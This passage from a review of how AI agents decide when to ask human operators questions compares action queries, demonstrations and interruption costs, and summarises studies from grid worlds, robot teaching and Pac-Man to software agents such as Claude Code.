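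The best version of PAC-EIG weights each state by how often the agent expects to visit it. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as the other two rules. The proof covers the unweighted version, not the weighted one that had the clear advantage. On an eight-by-eight grid where the agent could start anywhere, the risk rule roughly matched PAC-EIG, presumably because almost every state mattered.

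These results also qualify the pessimistic finding by Lopes and colleagues about grids with unrelated rewards, since even there an agent can ask fewer questions by ignoring squares it will never visit. Expected Myopic Gain already had this advantage in 2011, because it measures every gain from the agent's current state. Bajgar and colleagues did not test that method. They argue that calculating the improvement in the policy directly would take too much computation, because the agent would have to repeat its whole inference for every possible answer. Cohn and colleagues reduced the computation by using a fixed list of candidates and changing only their probabilities, which works if the list contains a candidate close to the truth.

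Fifty questions is a lot for a grid of 100 squares, but the number does not have to grow with the size of the world. If only a handful of squares are informative, doubling the length of the grid's sides means that an agent that asks at random needs about four times as many questions, while an agent that can identify the informative squares needs no more than before.

### Single actions or a stretch of driving

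Most of these rules assume that the operator will label isolated situations, but Bajgar and colleagues object that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural. Someone who has been driving for ten seconds already knows what the surrounding cars are doing, so choosing the next action takes almost no extra thought. With snapshots, the operator has to take in a new scene each time, and a still picture may not show how fast the other cars are moving.

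A demonstration is also always at least as informative as its first action, if the agent interprets it correctly. Bajgar and colleagues use this to extend their guarantee to demonstrations. The disadvantage is that the agent chooses only where the demonstration starts, and the operator decides where it goes from there.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) compared asking for a demonstration with asking for a single action, using small grids and a simulated operator. The agent learned more from one demonstration than from one action. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the agent learned more from the same number of single actions, each from a state it had chosen, than from a demonstration. The agent should therefore request a demonstration if giving one takes the operator no more effort than naming one action,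 but ask for nine single actions if a demonstration takes as much effort as naming nine.

On the grid with mud, water and lava, a single action was nearly as good as a whole demonstration, because almost all the information came from one decision. Similarly, at the fork in the road, the operator would choose a road once and then follow it for miles, so the agent would learn little more from a demonstration of the whole journey than from the choice alone.

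The usual response model makes long demonstrations look more informative than they are, because it treats every action as independent evidence. If a driver takes five time steps to turn onto the dry road and could change course at each one, the agent counts five separate choices. With even prior odds and a noise parameter of 0.5, its belief that mud is harmful would rise to more than 99 percent, compared with 77 percent after one answer. The driver made only one decision, so 77 percent is closer to what the evidence supports. A car needs steering so often that a minute of driving could make the agent almost certain of something false.

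Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a small movement of the steering wheel, Bajgar and colleagues are right, because nobody could tell from a snapshot whether to turn the wheel by two degrees or three. But the actions on the simulated highway were whole manoeuvres, and even a passenger could answer "Would you move left here?" The case for asking about single actions is therefore fairly strong for choices of this kind but weak for continuous control.

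Brown and colleagues offer another option for people who find it unnatural to name an action out of context. The robot carries out its current policy from a risky state, and the person marks which parts of its behaviour were good and which were bad. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it, but people in the study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found marking parts of a performance the hardest task.

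A short demonstration may be the best compromise for driving. The agent could start the simulator a few seconds before the fork, let the operator drive, and stop as soon as they have chosen a road. The operator would see the situation develop, and the agent would still decide which situation to ask about. Bajgar and colleagues tested demonstrations of at most five steps on one of their grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has since used the same approach on larger tasks, choosing where each demonstration starts. When interpreting a demonstration, the agent should count the turn as one choice, however many times the operator moved the wheel.

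## What questions cost in operator attention

Even a well-chosen question can be a mistake if the operator is busy. The earlier examples gave each question a single penalty, but that penalty has several parts. *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2012) describes an operator who has other work, such as running other robots, and is not always watching this one. When a question arrives, the operator has to finish or suspend that work, understand the question, think of an answer, express it, and then return to the other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2008 that measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed interruption, and research from 2004 showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when in a task it comes.

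At the fork, with even odds and α at 0.5, asking which road the operator would take is worth 0.49. Suppose the parts of the cost are as follows, in the same units as the reward:

| Part of the cost | Operator already watching | Operator busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Being interrupted | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Deciding | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answering | 0.05 | 0.05 |
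| Returning to other work | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For the same question at the same fork, the agent expects a net gain of 0.19 from asking an operator who is already watching, but an average loss of 0.11 from asking one who is busy. It should therefore ask only the operator who is already watching.

The kind of question mainly affects the cost of deciding. Suppose the operator finds it harder to say how bad mud is than to pick a road, so deciding costs 0.30 instead of 0.10. If the operator always answers correctly, the question about mud is worth 1.0. Its total cost when the operator is busy is 0.80, so the agent should still ask it. An easier question saves little if most of the cost comes from the interruption.

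Some of these costs also arise only once per interruption. If a busy operator has just answered one question about the fork, a second costs about 0.15, because they have already stopped work and understood the situation. The agent should therefore ask related questions together. The figures in the table are invented, though, and it is hard to see how a designer would find real ones, because someone has to decide how many minutes of the operator's time a muddy vehicle is worth.

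### When to stop asking

Each additional question usually helps less than the one before. In the 2010 grid world, the agent's first transition query was worth 0.715 on average, and the second added about 0.46, for a total of 1.17. The first reward query was worth 1.23, and the second added 1.08. If each question cost 0.6, the agent should have asked one transition query but at least two reward queries.

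Cohn and colleagues also tried longer series of transition queries in the grid. Each question tended to add less value than the one before, so once they subtracted a penalty per question, the agent's net value rose and then fell. It peaked after fewer questions when the penalty was higher.

This pattern is common but doesn't always hold. On the road that might be both muddy and blocked, the two answers were worth more together than separately. An agent that stops at the first question that isn't worth the operator's attention on its own would miss that gain.

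### Waiting until the answer matters

An agent can also save the operator's attention by asking later. Cohn and colleagues proposed that an agent should wait to ask a question if its next action would be the same whatever the operator said. A vehicle ten miles from the fork will keep driving whether or not the operator minds mud. By the time it gets there, it may have learned something that makes the question unnecessary.

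They tried this rule in the grid world, where the agent could ask one question and would get an immediate answer.

| When the agent asked | Value of a transition query | Value of a reward query |
|---|---|---|
| Before setting off | 0.715 | 1.23 |
| When the answer could change its next action | 0.869 | 1.23 |
| At a random time | 0.750 | 1.18 |

Waiting made transition queries 22 percent more valuable. The agent's moves sometimes took it the wrong way, so it did better to wait until it knew which bad square it had ended up near before asking how to get past it. Even waiting for a random length of time helped. Reward queries gained nothing from waiting, because knowing where the good and bad squares were helped the agent choose its route from the start.

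The cost of asking can also make an agent wait. Suppose the vehicle has only a one in two chance of reaching the fork. The action query is then worth about 0.25 in advance, which is less than a cost of 0.30. If the vehicle reaches the fork, the value rises to 0.49 and the agent should ask. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for waiting, because it already compares the gain from asking with the cost.

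### What to do before the answer arrives

But a vehicle that waits until it reaches the fork may have to sit there while the operator finishes a phone call. In their 2012 paper, Cohn and colleagues have the agent choose its question together with a plan for the time until the answer comes. The value of a question and a waiting plan is

reward collected while waiting + value of the best plan after the answer − cost of asking

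The second term depends on where the agent is when the answer arrives. Advice to take the dry road is of little use to a vehicle that has already driven a mile down the muddy one. The agent does not know exactly how long the operator will take to answer, so it averages over the possible delays. For each question, it finds the best plan for what to do while waiting, and then it picks the best combination of question and plan.

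The experiment used a program that assembled a machine from three components, with three possible types for each. The program had to pick a component and then a type, and could not change its choice. Every time step before the machine was finished carried a penalty of 0.2. The program could ask one action query, such as which type the user would choose for a certain component, and the answer came two steps later. A simulated user always gave the best answer, and asking itself carried no penalty.

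The program did best when it planned the question and the waiting time together. It asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile filled in the ones it was surer of. A program that asked but kept its original plan did less well, because it sometimes had to fill in the most useful component before an answer could arrive. A program that asked and then did nothing until it got an answer did worst. It did worse even than a program that never asked, because losing two steps hurt its performance more than the answer helped.

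So a question may not be worth asking even if it takes none of the operator's time. The best time for the vehicle to ask is probably a few minutes before the fork, when it will almost certainly need the answer and the operator still has time to give one. Planning when to ask takes more computation, but Cohn and colleagues cut the computing time by about 70 percent, with almost no loss, by treating similar outcomes as the same.

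The case of several robots competing for one operator was left for later work. With several robots, each robot's question also delays the operator's answers to the others, which no single robot would account for.

### Constant, occasional and invited questions

These calculations treat the operator as someone who simply answers and is never annoyed. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied how people react to different amounts of questioning. Twenty-four people taught the robot Simon simple concepts using coloured paper shapes. For example, a "house" was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. Each person taught four concepts, one in each of these ways:

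- Simon asked nothing.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing new, or when at least 80 percent of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Simon asked the teacher to swap one of the shapes, and the teacher then said whether the result was a house, so these were not action queries.

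Simon learned better when it asked questions, with no significant difference between the three ways of asking. Without questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught the concept exactly. People also rated Simon as more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions.

Participants disagreed about how often the learner should ask questions. When it asked constantly, one person said that teaching was easy "because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded or sidelined. When they had to choose between occasional questions and questions they invited, two thirds preferred to invite them. Some found the occasional questions confusing because they seemed to come at random.

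People answered a smaller share of the questions when Simon asked fewer, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One likely reason is that more of the occasional and invited questions were uninformative. Simon could change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a question it could already answer before it could ask a useful one, and teachers noticed. Teachers may also have been following their own plan by then. A needless question can therefore make people less willing to answer the next one, in addition to taking up their time.

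The comparison has weaknesses. Each concept was always paired with the same way of asking, so a concept that people found easy could have made its way of asking look better. Everyone also began with the session without questions. More importantly, the teachers had nothing else to do, so the study shows how people feel about questions when they have set aside time to teach, but gives little evidence about interrupting someone doing another job. Even in this setting, questions did not significantly shorten the sessions, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept.

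### Rules for when to ask

Chernova and Veloso's simulated car asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold limits questions somewhat as a fee would, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so the car can ask needless questions.

In their 2016 paper *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem in practice. They had one program teach another to play Pac-Man. The teacher's advice was always an action, so each request for advice was an action query. Unlike the agents in most of the earlier examples, the student could also see the game's score and learn from it. The teacher could give only a limited amount of advice.

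Attention was measured by the number of states the teacher had to look at and by how long the teaching lasted. Which measure matters depends on the setting. Someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the burden is how often they have to look up. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot cares more about how long the teaching takes.

The student scored highest when the teacher watched constantly and stepped in whenever it was about to make a serious mistake. After 200 games with the teacher, it averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. The teacher had to look at about 72,000 states to do this, but no more than about 6,400 when the student decided when to ask.

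Amir and colleagues then had the student call for attention when it estimated that its best and worst actions differed a lot in value, and had the teacher decide whether the student needed advice. The student learned about as well as when the teacher watched constantly, and the teacher looked at about 65,000 states, or 11 percent fewer. But the teaching lasted 140 games instead of 90. For a student that had already practised alone for 300 games, the saving was much larger, about 92,000 states, and the teaching took only ten games longer.

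The student did worse when it called for attention in uncertain or unfamiliar states than when it called at random. It treated a small difference between its action values as uncertainty, but a small difference often means that the choice hardly matters. In those cases, the teacher looked and found nothing worth correcting. Asking about a parking space wastes attention in the same way when the operator barely cares where the vehicle parks. Amir and colleagues point out that Pac-Man has many moments when one wrong move is fatal. They expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be better guides where an agent can easily undo its mistakes.

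Asking based on confidence did better in a simulated moon landing. In *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, Avraham and Mirsky (2024) trained a program to control the fuel while another agent chose which engines to fire. The program could ask a computer "oracle" for the best action, a true action query. The study compared three rules for when to ask: ask when the answer should reduce uncertainty enough, ask unless the program gives its chosen action a probability above 0.95, and learn from experience when asking leads to success.

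| Rule | Questions per 200 steps | Failure rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 34.3% | 212 |
| Always ask during training | 200 | 21.9% | 205 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty | 18 | 27.5% | 206 |
| Ask when confidence is low | 20 | 23.9% | 208 |
| Learn when to ask | 190 | 28.6% | 208 |

The confidence rule achieved most of the reduction in failures with a tenth of the questions. However, the failure rates varied widely between runs, and the total reward was no higher than without questions. If the reward is what the operator cares about, these results give no evidence that the questions were worth even a little of the operator's attention.

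A confidence rule also cannot help an agent that is confidently wrong. In one of Avraham and Mirsky's smaller tests, the agent had to accept a failure at one step to succeed later. Under the confidence rule, it failed about half the time. When it learned when to ask, and could keep asking after training, it failed about 8 percent of the time on average, although this also varied a lot between runs. Avraham and Mirsky did not set how much each question should count against the agent, because that depends on the task. Their rules therefore reduce the number of questions without showing whether any particular question is worthwhile.

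### What software agents ask their users

Millions of people now work with agents that can interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops working. A language model sorted 500,000 turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. The most common reasons were these:

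| Reason for stopping | Share | Nearest kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Comparison query |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Request for facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Request for missing information |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | Request for access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Request for approval |

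None of these is clearly an action query. The closest is the choice between approaches, but the agent has already chosen the options. A request for approval is narrower still. If the user approves, the agent learns that its plan is acceptable but not that it is the best one, and if the user refuses, it doesn't learn what to do instead. An open question such as "How would you fix this?" would give it that information, but answering would take the user more effort.

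Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the findings, Claude Code asked in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that it asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns in sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share. The two samples cover different users and mixtures of tasks, so neither figure is a general rate.

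Users may still have much to do when an agent asks few questions. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of turns. Some of those corrections must have taken longer than answering a question, though nobody knows how many a question would have prevented.

Agents also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23 percent of the cases where something was missing, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions all the models asked, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already said.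 On tasks that involved taking an action, agents mostly asked for confirmation, and they usually did so when the user had requested a chance to review first.

### Whether asking improves the work

Asking questions did not reliably improve results in *PersonaCUABench*. In comparisons of the same model on the same task, four models did better when they asked and five did worse. This was partly because the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task 9 percent of the time.

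Gulati and colleagues measured the value of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of short tasks. "Goal" means the agent did not know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

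| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

This fits the 2010 rule of asking when the answer would change the next action. The goal affects almost everything the agent does, so it should ask about the goal straight away. An agent that spends 30 steps building a table by calendar quarter before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters has wasted most of that work.

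Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none seems too strong. On one set of programming tasks, information about the goal provided after 90 percent of the work still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. The steep decline appeared only in the short tasks, and the results for goal information come from just 18 combinations of model and task.

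When the researchers let three older models decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came almost halfway through, which on the short tasks would have been too late for most questions about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked the most but completed fewer tasks than Claude. The questions were requests for missing information, and the researchers had written the answers in advance.

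*SWE-Clar* (2026) also supports asking questions early. Two models each wrote 100 pieces of software for a client whose requirements were incomplete. In one version they asked all their questions before they started coding, and in the other they could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked everything first, and on 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. An ideal agent would never do worse for having the option to ask later, so these models evidently used it badly, perhaps by putting off questions they should have asked at the start.

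One remedy is to check each question before asking it. *CONTRA* (2026) found that programming agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An older method asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, which produces many unnecessary questions. The *CONTRA* method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does and drops the rest. It balanced missed and unnecessary questions best for all four agents tested. The method is close to the principle behind Expected Myopic Gain, but it doesn't account for how much the change matters or how much of the operator's attention the question takes.

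### How people respond to being asked

Claude Code's default settings require users to approve every action, and many people eventually turn this off. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have decided to watch and step in when necessary rather than approve each step. This is stronger evidence about requests for approval than about questions in general, and the experienced users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

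Answering questions can also make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two comparison queries about their preferences, each with two options, such as installing the lock themselves or having someone do it. The assistant then made a recommendation, which broke one of the stated requirements in two cases out of three.

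People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they read the recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the others. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the assistant followed the preferences of the people it had asked and picked at random for the others, who therefore had more reason to want changes.

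Comparing only the people who had answered questions avoids this problem. They accepted 60 percent of the recommendations when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about, but 43 percent when it was elsewhere. Someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might not notice that it would arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, so they see less need to check. An assistant that asks about installation should therefore point out the delivery date when it makes its recommendation.
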